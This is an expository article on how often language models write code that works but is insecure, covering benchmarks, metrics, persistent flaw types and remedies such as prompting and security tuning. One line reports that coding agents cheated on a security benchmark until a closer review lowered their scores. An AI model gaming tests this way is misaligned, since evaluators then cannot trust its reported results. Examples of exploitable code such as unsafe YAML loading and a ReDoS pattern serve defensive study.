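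## Security flaws in working code: how many, which kinds and why

Developers who search their training data for duplicated helpers would still keep the unsafe `log_message`, because it repeats no existing function and passes its tests. Researchers have to run functional and security tests on the same programs to learn how often models write code that works but is unsafe.

### Two ways to count

Suppose that a model writes ten versions each of `log_message` and `save_upload`:

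| Function | Versions | Pass the functional tests | Also pass the security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `log_message` | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| `save_upload` | 10 | 8 | 3 |

The *functionality-security gap* is the share of programs that pass the functional tests minus the share that pass both kinds. In this case 17 of 20 programs work (85%) and 3 of 20 are also secure (15%), so the gap is 70 percentage points. To allow for several attempts, researchers apply the pass@k formula twice. The first result, func@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ programs works. The second, func-sec@k, is the probability that at least one both works and is secure. The gap is the difference:

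$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

With five attempts, the model always produces a working version of both functions, so func@5 is 1. It produces a secure `save_upload` with a probability of about 0.92, as in the earlier pass@5 example, but never a secure `log_message`. The average of the two probabilities is 0.46, which is 0.54 below func@5. Extra attempts improve security only on tasks where the model sometimes writes a safe version.

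The *conditional vulnerability rate* (CVR) is the share of working programs that are insecure, the same ratio that Ren proposed as a measure of false confidence. If $p$ programs work and $b$ of them are also secure, then

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{p-b}{p}$$

which gives $(17-3)/17 \approx 82\%$ for the table above.

For a single attempt, the gap equals the share of programs that work multiplied by the CVR. A model's working code can therefore become safer while its gap grows. If half of an old model's programs work and half of those are insecure, its gap is 25 points. If all of a new model's programs work and 30% are insecure, its gap is 30 points, even though its working programs are less likely to be insecure than the old model's.

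### How CWEval tests a program

The two studies that track these measures across successive models both use CWEval, whose 119 tasks cover 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task, the model receives the start of a source file, with the imports, a function's signature and a comment describing what the function should do, and writes the function's body. Every task involves something an attacker could exploit, but the comment doesn't mention security, so the results show how secure the code is when programmers don't ask for security.

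Each task has a functional test suite, a security test for one weakness and two reference solutions. One solution passes only the functional tests, and the other also passes the security test. The pair shows that a safe solution exists and that the tests can distinguish it from an unsafe one.

CWEval tests each function alone, so it can flag a function that would be harmless in the full program. In the real `shelf`, for example, the code that calls `log_message` might already remove line breaks. CWEval can also miss flaws, because it tries only one attack.

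### Seven families of models over three versions

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Ruhr University Bochum, October 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 32 models from seven families, two of them proprietary (OpenAI's and Google's) and five from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. For each family, the researchers chose three successive versions of the flagship model and any smaller, cheaper model released alongside them. Each model wrote 100 programs for every task, which made 380,800 in all.

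With one attempt per task, the gaps of the newest flagships ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This table shows how much each family's gap changed between its first and its newest flagship, in percentage points:

| Family | Newest flagship | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 | −16.0 |
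| MiniMax | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 | −8.5 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 (may be chance) |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 | −7.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 | No clear change |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (may be chance) | −10.7 |

Every family narrowed its gap on at least one of the two measures, but none closed it. The table doesn't show which developer improves fastest, because the three OpenAI flagships span 26 months and the three MiniMax flagships span less than six.

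With one attempt, about 44% of the working programs from Google's first model were insecure, compared with 30% of those from its newest model. By this measure, Google's newer models are clearly safer. The gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were both working and secure hardly changed, because both shares rose by about the same amount. But the share that worked rose from 69% to 94%, so insecure programs made up a smaller proportion of the working ones.

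The gap did not narrow with every new version. OpenAI's was narrowest at the middle version, GPT-5, and about three points wider at GPT-5.6 Sol. With 50 attempts, the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot gaps widened at the middle version and then narrowed. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed these changes, and developers cannot assume that each upgrade improves security.

In 13 of 22 comparisons between a smaller model and a flagship of the same generation, there was no significant difference. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote as much working and secure code. DeepSeek V4 Flash is more worrying because its programs worked nearly as often as the flagship's, but fewer of them were secure. A team that compared only functional scores would not have noticed the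 difference.

Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because CWEval is older than most of these models and its tasks may have been in their training data. The flaws that remained are hard to explain this way.

### Flaws that persist and flaws that return

Nearly all working solutions from every family and version had log injection, the weakness in `log_message`, because they wrote the message into the log unchanged. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) was almost as common. A web server's reply begins with header lines, and an attacker who can put a line break in a header's value can add headers or replace the page. The inspected programs checked that the value was text but didn't remove line breaks before using it. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the main exception, with more than half of its working solutions secure, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that improvement.

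Server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address it should not, became less common in every model family. For cross-site scripting, the newest OpenAI flagship had a CVR of zero and DeepSeek's and MiniMax's rates fell sharply, but Qwen's models stayed at the maximum. Path traversal still affected at least half of the working solutions from each family's newest model, except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

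Newer models also brought back flaws that older ones had avoided. One task is to search a text for a pattern that the caller supplies. Earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search. The newest ones treated the pattern as a *regular expression*, a notation in which one pattern can match many texts. This added capability lets an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text choose a combination that takes extremely long to check. With the pattern `(a+)+$` and a text of 31 a's followed by a b, a simple matching program may try about a billion ways ($2^{30}$) of dividing the a's into groups before failing.

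OpenAI's newest models also did worse than its first on out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow (CWE-190) among the newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. However, several types of weakness appear in only one or two tasks, so a large change may come from a model solving one problem differently.

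### An earlier study with a gloomier conclusion

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) had used the same benchmark in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. They tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, generating ten programs per task with each model. After ten attempts, the gap was 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. They conclude that the proprietary models improved only slightly and that the open-weight models stagnated.

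Their own results show more than a "marginal" improvement. The summary's figure of about five points roughly matches the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, the first step in the series. Over all four GPT versions, the gap with one attempt fell from 36.0 to 14.4 points, a cut of 60%. The Bochum researchers measured a similar fall for OpenAI's models, from 30 to 13 points. For Claude Sonnet, the gap narrowed by 12.9 points in the first set of results.

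The studies disagree more seriously about open-weight models. Cannavale and colleagues found no significant change in Llama's gap, but all five open-weight families in the later study improved. With one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, had nearly the same gap as Llama 4 Scout (28 points against 29.6). Llama was therefore not very representative of open-weight models in general, and Cannavale and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to others, such as DeepSeek.

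The choice of dates probably exaggerated the contrast as well. By the paper's dates, the Llama models cover April 2024 to January 2025, while the GPT models run until December 2025. GPT's gap had narrowed by only 4.7 points by November 2024, so most of its improvement came in a period when the study has no Llama models. The last Llama model is also in a different size class from the first three, because the researchers didn't have the computing power to run the largest version.

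Both studies found log injection and response splitting in nearly all working solutions, and more out-of-bounds reads in newer proprietary models. In the earlier study, the CVR for such reads rose from 0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 100% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to newer models' attempts at sophisticated memory handling. That is plausible, but the same jump could also occur if there were only a few relevant tasks and the model changed its usual solution to them.

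They also disagree about how much the programming language matters. Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap developed similarly in all five languages and concluded that language was not a major factor. The Bochum researchers broke the results down by weakness and found very large differences, which an average for a whole language can hide.

### How the language and the prompt affect security

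The clearest difference between languages concerns *signed tokens*. When a user logs in, a website can give the browser a token, which is a short text that identifies the user and is signed with a secret key. The website checks the signature on each later visit. The token also specifies its signing algorithm, and a secure program accepts only the algorithm it was written to use. Across all 32 models, the CVR for this check was 73% in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python.

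Two of the researchers inspected samples to find out why. The insecure programs in Go, C and JavaScript checked the signature with the key, but accepted any HMAC algorithm. This is less serious than not checking the signature, because an attacker would still need the key to forge a token. Python's token library does not decode a token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithms, so almost every Python program contained `algorithms=["HS256"]`.

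In another task, the prompt itself leads models toward the flaw. YAML is a text format that programs often use for settings, and PyYAML, the usual Python library for reading it, has an unsafe loader that can run commands hidden in the text. The task's file imports that loader. In simplified form, a model has this choice:

```python
import yaml
from yaml import Loader                      # supplied by the task

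settings = yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)    # unsafe
settings = yaml.safe_load(text)              # safe
```

About four fifths of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used the imported loader. Every inspected program that called `safe_load` instead was secure. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none of the working programs had the flaw. The newest DeepSeek models did worse on this weakness than their predecessors, and almost all of their working solutions were insecure.

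The import makes the test harder than an ordinary request, though programmers often ask for code in files that already contain unsafe imports. The result matches Pearce and colleagues' 2021 study of Copilot, in which a single unsafe function above the request made nearly all the suggestions unsafe.

Safe code takes more work in C. To display a username on a web page safely, a program has to *escape* it by replacing characters such as `<` with harmless codes. Python needs only `html.escape(username)`, but in C the model has to write its own escaping function. The insecure C programs skipped this step and attached the name to the page with `strcat(message, username)`. Every working C program that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for this weakness was insecure, although the rate for Google's smaller models was near zero in Go and Python. Overall, C had the highest CVR of the five languages for 27 of the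 32 models.

The Bochum researchers conclude that models use the most direct solution that the language or the prompt offers. The results for code that evaluates a formula also fit this conclusion. JavaScript has no built-in expression parser, and most models passed the user's text straight to `eval`, which runs it as a program. In Python, they usually parsed the expression first.

Unpacking an archive is a less obvious fit. A file in an archive can have a name such as `../shelf.py`, which creates the same danger as in `save_upload`. In C and C++, models copied an unsafe example from the prompt, and in Python they unpacked everything at once by calling `extractall` without a filter. In Go, they had neither an example nor such a convenient function, and most wrote their own check. The models were therefore safest in Go, where they had to write the most code themselves. Perhaps they were copying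 a good habit because public Go code for this job usually includes the check, but the study didn't examine any training data.

These explanations come from reading the programs rather than from experiments that changed the tasks. Removing the unsafe import from the YAML task, or adding an escaping function to the C tasks, would show how much each factor contributes. The researchers still sensibly recommend putting safe functions where they will appear in the model's input and making the safe call a library's default.

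### Complete applications and whole repositories

Coding agents rarely write isolated functions. In BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web applications, attacks succeed against about half of the programs that pass the functional tests.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in existing projects. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 requests for new features in about 100 repositories and covers 79 types of weakness. Human-written functional and security tests check each result. One request is to give GitPython, a Python library for using Git, a "secure" method for copying a repository. Some options make Git run other programs, so the method must refuse dangerous ones, but the request doesn't mention them.

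The best agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 11.8% of the tasks correctly and securely. Of the agents' solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure. Claude 4 Sonnet was released in May 2025, so these figures are mainly useful as a baseline for newer models.

A July 2026 study tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on SusVibes and on CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short pieces of code. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the security flaw being tested. In one of the tests, the model that wrote the most working code ranked last for security.

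Checkmarx, a company that sells security testing, started and paid for the study. An independent organisation, The Weather Report Inc., carried it out and controlled the design and conclusions. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* gives 24% to 36% as the secure share of the *working* code, while the other account gives it as the share of all answers. On Checkmarx's reading, between 20% and 34% of all answers would be working and secure, so the difference is small compared with the gap between working answers and those that are also secure.

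Endor Labs, another security company, maintains a ranking of agents on tasks from real projects. In April 2026, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gave these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two different agents:

| Agent | Working | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% |

Both rows use the same model, so changing the agent changed how often the code worked by 22 points, but how often it was secure by less than 2. If only working solutions were counted as secure, most of the additional working solutions in Cursor were insecure.

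Security benchmarks based on public projects can also suffer from contamination, since the official fixes are public. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* reports that newer models, especially Claude Opus 4.8, had strong initial results, but a closer review lowered them. Some scores had been too high because the scoring was faulty and agents had cheated in ways that earlier checks missed. After the correction, Cursor with GPT-5.5 still ranked first, and the gap between working and secure code was still large.

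### Veracode's pass rates

The most widely reported figures come from Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools and so benefits from evidence that generated code needs scanning. The company has models complete functions in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#, without asking for secure code, and checks the results with its own static analysis tool. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest security pass rate, at 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the average had risen only one percentage point from 55% in the first round, although nearly all the code compiled.

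In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average score of 62%, the first meaningful increase in that average. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%, one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025. One point is less than one task on an 80-task test. Veracode (2026) called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%, which is lower than the 2025 scores for both GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 (70%).

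The average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared it with the pass rates that Veracode published for each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The October rates average 50.4%, not 62%, and are only about one point higher than in July. Vonk suggests that some types may have more tasks than others, which could explain the figures in this table if about two thirds of the tasks concerned cryptography and SQL. This is a poor explanation for the rates by language, which average 52.9%. Java has the lowest rate, at 31%, but the other three languages still average only about 60%.

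The October round also covered 18 models instead of 11, so part of the six-point rise may come from a stronger selection of models. The rise is therefore weak evidence that any particular model's code became safer. The low rate for log injection is much better supported, because CWEval found the same weakness with live attacks.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes the low rates for log injection and cross-site scripting to the difficulty of following a user's input through an application, but this can't be the whole explanation. In CWEval, the function that writes the log receives the message directly as an argument, and models almost never removed the line breaks, though doing so takes one step.

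### Why the published rates differ

These are the shares of working code that the studies found insecure, worked out from their published figures where necessary:

| Test | What the model writes | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One function | About 30% |
| BaxBench | A complete server application | Around half |
| Checkmarx-funded study, four models | Short pieces of code and features in repositories | About two thirds to three quarters |
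| Endor Labs, Cursor with GPT-5.5 | Changes to real projects | About 72% |
| SusVibes, agents in the original study | Features in repositories | 79% |

Veracode's figures don't belong in this table because the company doesn't test whether the code does its job. This matters more than it may seem, since a function that does nothing is usually secure. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs work, and that 30 of these are insecure. Of the 40 broken programs, 35 contain no flaw because they never get as far as the dangerous step. The same 100 programs then have three different security scores:

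| Definition of the score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs without a flaw | (30 + 35) / 100 | 65% |
| Working programs without a flaw | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Programs that work and have no flaw | 30 / 100 | 30% |

The method of detection can change the measured rate of flaws just as much. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an early benchmark that checked Copilot's code for targeted weaknesses. CodeQL found them in 18% of the samples, while people who read the code found them in 74%. Static tools also raise false alarms, which testers can avoid by attacking the running code.

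Differences in how the tests detect flaws may partly explain their conflicting results for cross-site scripting. In October 2026, the 18 models Veracode tested failed an average of 82% of those tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had no insecure working solutions in CWEval. The different tasks and Veracode's averaging across models could also contribute to the gap.

Larger programs also give a model more opportunities for a mistake. If each security-sensitive function independently has a 10% chance of being insecure, an application with seven such functions has at least one flaw 52% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^7 \approx 0.52$. A model could therefore do much worse on BaxBench than on CWEval even if each function it writes is just as likely to be secure.

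Above all, the researchers chose tasks that invite a flaw, so none of these rates applies to generated code in general. A function that adds up fines, for example, gives an attacker little to exploit. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* also cites a study in which at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4 had an exploitable vulnerability. SusVibes, at the other extreme, takes its tasks from real vulnerabilities in public projects, so human programmers had already written each feature insecurely at least once. The 79% rate for agents therefore doesn't show that they are less careful than people.

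## Whether insecure code comes from missing knowledge or from default habits

A model that leaves line breaks in `log_message` may never have learned that a line break can be used to forge a log entry. Or it may know this and still leave them in, because the request only mentions storing a message. New information would help if the model lacks the knowledge, but a model with a bad habit needs something that makes it use what it already knows.

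A model "knows" a weakness, in this sense, if it can recognise it or write the safe code under some prompt. The two explanations predict different results:

| Situation | If the knowledge is missing | If the cause is habit |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews its own program | It misses the flaw | It detects the flaw |
| The prompt asks for secure code | Little changes | The code becomes safer |
| The prompt names the weakness | Little changes without an explanation of the fix | The code becomes much safer |
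| Developers train it on a few safe examples | It improves on the weaknesses in the examples | It also improves on others |

Suppose a model can write safe code for a share $k$ of tasks and does so unasked on a share $a$ of those. Its default rate of safe code is $k \times a$. A good reminder raises $a$ without changing $k$, so $k$ is at least the rate of safe code with the best reminder.

In the network programs described earlier, one omission clearly came from habit rather than missing knowledge. When asked which checks a DNS resolver needs, 13 of 14 models named the one that mixes capital and small letters, but none of their 42 programs included it.

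### Models as reviewers of their own code

In *Broken by Default*, Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux tested whether models can find flaws in their own code. They had five models write code for 50 prompts that invite a flaw, then selected 89 programs in which their tool had found an input that triggers one. When each model reviewed its own programs, the models detected 70 of the 89 flaws, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. The five models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The main part of the study covers some newer models, but they did not review their own code.

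Every program in this test was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the models would have raised a false alarm. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge 400 vulnerable and 400 safe programs. It flagged 91% of the vulnerable programs, but also 76% of the safe ones. Some of those false alarms may have been justified, because each "safe" program corrects one known flaw and could contain others. But a reviewer that flagged 76% of programs at random would catch about 68 of 89 flaws, so catching 70 of 89 is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks.

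Audits of real software provide better evidence. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), the flaws had existed for decades and let attackers take over a server without a password. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them.

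In CWEval, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same trouble with log injection as every other model family. A model that can help experts find such an obscure flaw in an audit probably knows that a line break in a log is dangerous. But the audit was a very different task, because the experts chose the target and the whole purpose was to find flaws, whereas someone who asks for a log function hasn't mentioned flaws.

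### Asking for security and naming the weakness

If habit is the cause, a request for secure code should help. In *Broken by Default*, it lowered the share of vulnerable programs by only four points, which is ten programs out of 250. The change ranged from 12 points fewer for Mistral Large to 2 points more for Llama 3.3. For code that reserves memory, the instruction made practically no difference. A typical C program contained this line:

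```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each integer takes 4 bytes. If `n` is $2^{30}+1$, multiplying it by 4 gives $2^{32}+4$, which is too large for a 32-bit number and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves 4 bytes for more than a billion integers, and writing them overwrites other memory. Blain and Noiseux argue that public C code rarely checks for this, and that models learn the pattern too thoroughly for an instruction to override it.

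That may be right, but their proof of the flaw assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit computer, the product of a 32-bit `n` and 4 fits, so many programmers would consider the check unnecessary. They also determined which programs were vulnerable using a tool from their company, Cobalt AI. The small effect is therefore poor evidence that models ignore security instructions in general.

Xu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used CyberNative, a collection of programming tasks that each come with a safe and an unsafe solution, and compared three prompts. One contained only the task, and another added a general request for secure code. For the last, a separate model read the task and predicted which weaknesses it might invite, and a program added their official descriptions and standard remedies from the CWE catalogue. Xu and colleagues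 call this method BRACE. These are the average shares of safe programs for six commercial models:

| Language | Task only | Request for secure code | Likely weaknesses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 8.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| Java | 39.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Python | 17.3% | 79.2% | 97.7% |
| All | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |

By this measure, $k$ is at least 95%, so the models wrote safe code without being asked on at most 23% of the tasks they could solve safely ($21.8/95.4$). This is the strongest evidence that insecure code from current commercial models comes from habit rather than missing knowledge.

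The default rate is probably too low, however, because some tasks ask for the unsafe solution. One asks for a C++ program that uses `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, to copy "This is a long string" from a 20-character array into a 10-character one. A model that does this gets no credit, although it may have followed the request rather than a habit. A standard C++ compiler would also reject the literal answer, because the text doesn't fit the 20-character array either. The score doesn't reflect this, because a small trained model computes it from the program's text without running the program.

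CWEval avoids both problems, since its prompts rarely dictate an unsafe call and its tests run the code. Xu and colleagues gave six open models ten attempts at each task:

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 81.1% | 49.7% | 31.4 points |
| Request for secure code | 80.8% | 61.9% | 18.9 points |
| Likely weaknesses named | 78.9% | 69.6% | 9.2 points |

Naming the likely weaknesses closed about 70% of the gap without any training, at a cost of about two points in working code.

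To test whether the added text helped by explaining fixes the models didn't know, Xu and colleagues varied it for four smaller open models on CyberNative. With full descriptions of the relevant weaknesses, 91.2% of the programs were safe. The rate was 88.0% with only the weaknesses' numbers and names, but 44.2% with randomly chosen weaknesses. A name such as "SQL injection" doesn't explain how to prevent the attack, so the models must already have learned most of the fixes.

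The models often failed to work out which weakness mattered. When they had to find and repair the flaws in their own drafts, only 54.9% of the programs were safe. The problem thus lies somewhere between knowledge and habit, since the models can write the defence but don't reliably recognise when a task needs it.

Users can't be expected to make that connection for the model. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure.

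### Signs of security inside the model

A model's internal activations might show whether it distinguishes safe from unsafe code while it writes. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for such a signal in six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They showed each model a safe and an unsafe version of a program, labelled A and B in random order, and recorded its activations at one answer or the other. Averaging over many pairs gives a direction for security:

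$$v = \text{mean}(\text{activations at safe answers}) - \text{mean}(\text{activations at unsafe answers})$$

About 50 pairs were enough for a stable result. The directions for Python and C++ had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means identical. The security directions were much less similar to a direction for functional correctness, at 0.02 to 0.44, so they don't just represent good code in general.

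Wendlinger and colleagues then compared $v$ with the activations for each token of a program. In a function that hashed passwords safely, the tokens most aligned with $v$ were in the safe code, while the version that used MD5 contained tokens strongly opposed to $v$. They conclude that models are often aware of a vulnerability as they write it. But the activations at a token are computed from that token, so this doesn't show that the model detected the vulnerability before writing `md5`. It may have detected it only afterward, using the same ability it would use to review finished code.

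To test whether the signal affects what a model writes, they added $v$ to the activations in a middle layer during generation. On CodeGuard+, a benchmark with functional tests and static analysis, this raised the share of working and secure programs for all six models. The gain ranged from 0.9 points for StarCoder2 to 7.5 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, whose share rose from 52.8% to 60.3%. Subtracting $v$, which should have lowered the share, did so for four models but slightly raised it for Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama. The direction therefore has some influence on the code, but it is far too weak to explain most of the flaws, and adding it helped much less than naming the weakness did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

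### Whether confidence tracks security

If habit were the whole explanation, a model should at least be able to say afterwards which of its programs are insecure. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. The models wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks and estimated the probability that each one was secure. The researchers grouped the estimates into ten ranges and calculated the *expected calibration error*:

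$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,\left|\text{share secure}_i - \text{average confidence}_i\right|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of programs in range $i$ and $N$ is the total. A model that assigns every program a 60% chance of being secure when 14% are secure has an error of 0.46, about the same as GPT-4o mini's. The error was about 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all three models were overconfident.

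Part of this error comes from the question's wording. The prompt told the models to assume that the program worked, but the researchers counted every broken program as insecure. Among working programs only, the errors fell to 0.29, 0.29 and 0.15. These errors are still large, so at least these older or cheaper models had unreliable knowledge of their own flaws.

Siddiq and colleagues also had the models repair programs they were unsure about. Some flaws can be fixed by adding a check, but others require replacing a dangerous function, such as `pickle`, a Python tool for loading stored data that can also run commands hidden in that data. The models never repaired a flaw of the second kind. They kept the dangerous call and added superficial checks around it. *SoK* (2026) proposes a separate category for such code, which appears to follow a security practice but remains vulnerable.

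The zero looks like missing knowledge, but the prompt had also told the models to preserve the program's functionality. When Siddiq and colleagues explicitly allowed them to replace the function, the results changed:

| Model | Flaw removed, ordinary request | Flaw removed, replacement allowed | Flaw removed, safe examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 35.4% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 42.0% | 61.0% |
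| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0% | 0.4% | 64.6% |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash could often make the replacement once they were allowed to, so they failed partly because they interpreted the request cautiously. Qwen3-Coder-Next needed examples, which fits better with missing knowledge. But these replacements were counted even when the program was broken. With examples, only 0.4% to 3.3% of the repaired programs were both working and secure. GPT-4o mini's most common mistake was just leaving out a line break that the tests expected after "Greetings!".

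### Where knowledge really is missing

Small models gain much less from a reminder. On CWEval, a general request for secure code left the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3's share of working and secure code at 30.3%, and naming the weaknesses raised it to only 42.9%. The share for the larger and newer Qwen3.6-27B rose from 71.4% to 87.4% with the general request, and to 89.1% with the weaknesses named, when its gap was only 2.5 points. This suggests that missing knowledge matters more in small models and habit more in large ones, although two models are too few to establish it.

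Reminders also help less in whole projects. Siddiq and colleagues gave their three models descriptions of known vulnerabilities and relevant files, then asked for patches. Only 7% to 16% of the patches worked and stopped the attack. Many didn't build, so the result reflects general difficulty with large projects as well as a lack of security knowledge. Kadam notes that most working solutions in SusVibes were insecure even when the request hinted at the vulnerability. In Kadam's own tests of current models, more capable models wrote more secure code, but leading agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

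Rarely used libraries are another likely gap in a model's knowledge. Training data contains few examples of them, so the model may call a security function that doesn't exist. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), adding a library's documentation to the prompt reduces such errors for rare functions but can lower accuracy on common ones.

Some rules aren't in public code at all. Suppose that volunteers at the village library may look up members' loans, but that the library has agreed to hide children's loans from them. A model writes this function for `shelf`:

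```python
def loans_for(member_id: int) -> list[Loan]:
    """Return a member's current loans."""
    return [loan for loan in all_loans() if loan.member_id == member_id]
```

A volunteer can use the code to see any child's loans. This weakness is called missing authorization (CWE-862). A reminder might lead the model to add a permission check, but the model still couldn't determine who should have access. A larger model would have the same problem, because the access rule is recorded only in the minutes of a meeting.

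### Security tuning

The oldest remedies use additional training. SVEN, from 2023, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a short series of vectors, placed before the prompt, to steer the model towards safe code. SafeCoder, from 2024, trains the model itself on several hundred vulnerability fixes from public projects, so that it prefers the corrected version. So few examples can't teach much about security that pre-training left out, so if they help, they probably do so mostly by changing the model's habits.

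SafeCoder and SVEN looked very successful when researchers measured security and function separately. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to the same programs. CodeQL rated 64.8% of the programs requested from SafeCoder secure, but only 3.0% passed tests of both function and security. For SVEN, the figures were 66.3% and 5.8%. SafeCoder didn't produce 27% of the requested programs, and 37% didn't run.

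The 3.0% figure is not very certain, because a stricter count in the same paper, which requires a program to pass the same tests and satisfy three reviewing tools, gives a higher figure of 10.2%. Tessa and colleagues didn't test the underlying model, CodeLlama 7B, without SafeCoder, so their results can't show how much of the failure the tuning caused.

Other studies provide that comparison. These are the shares of programs that were both working and secure on the first attempt:

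| Model | Benchmark | Before | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | CWEval | 19.0% | 4.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | CodeGuard+ | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Mistral 7B | CWEval | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 7B | CodeGuard+ | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CodeGuard+ | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | CodeGuard+ | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeGuard+ | 51.2% | 56.5% |

Wendlinger and colleagues measured the CodeLlama and Mistral results using the published SafeCoder models. The other three results come from *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025), which repeated the training on newer models. The method substantially harmed CodeLlama but had small, mixed effects on the other models. It can also weaken unrelated skills, as when DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's score on BigCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming, fell from 39.5% to 14.8%. These results don't show what a leading developer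 could achieve by making security part of a much larger training run.

### Guidance and safe code in the prompt

Shi and Zhang's own method, RESCUE, uses the same kind of vulnerability fixes as SafeCoder, but puts them in the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. Group past fixes by CWE number, and have a model summarise each group as short guidelines.
2. Cut each fix down to the lines that matter for security.
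3. For a new task, have the model write a draft and describe what could go wrong, and use both to search the collection.
4. Give the model the most relevant guidelines and safe example, and have it write the final program.

On CodeGuard+, RESCUE raised the share of programs that were both working and secure by 2.5 to 13.6 percentage points for all six models tested. It beat the next best method by an average of 4.8 points.

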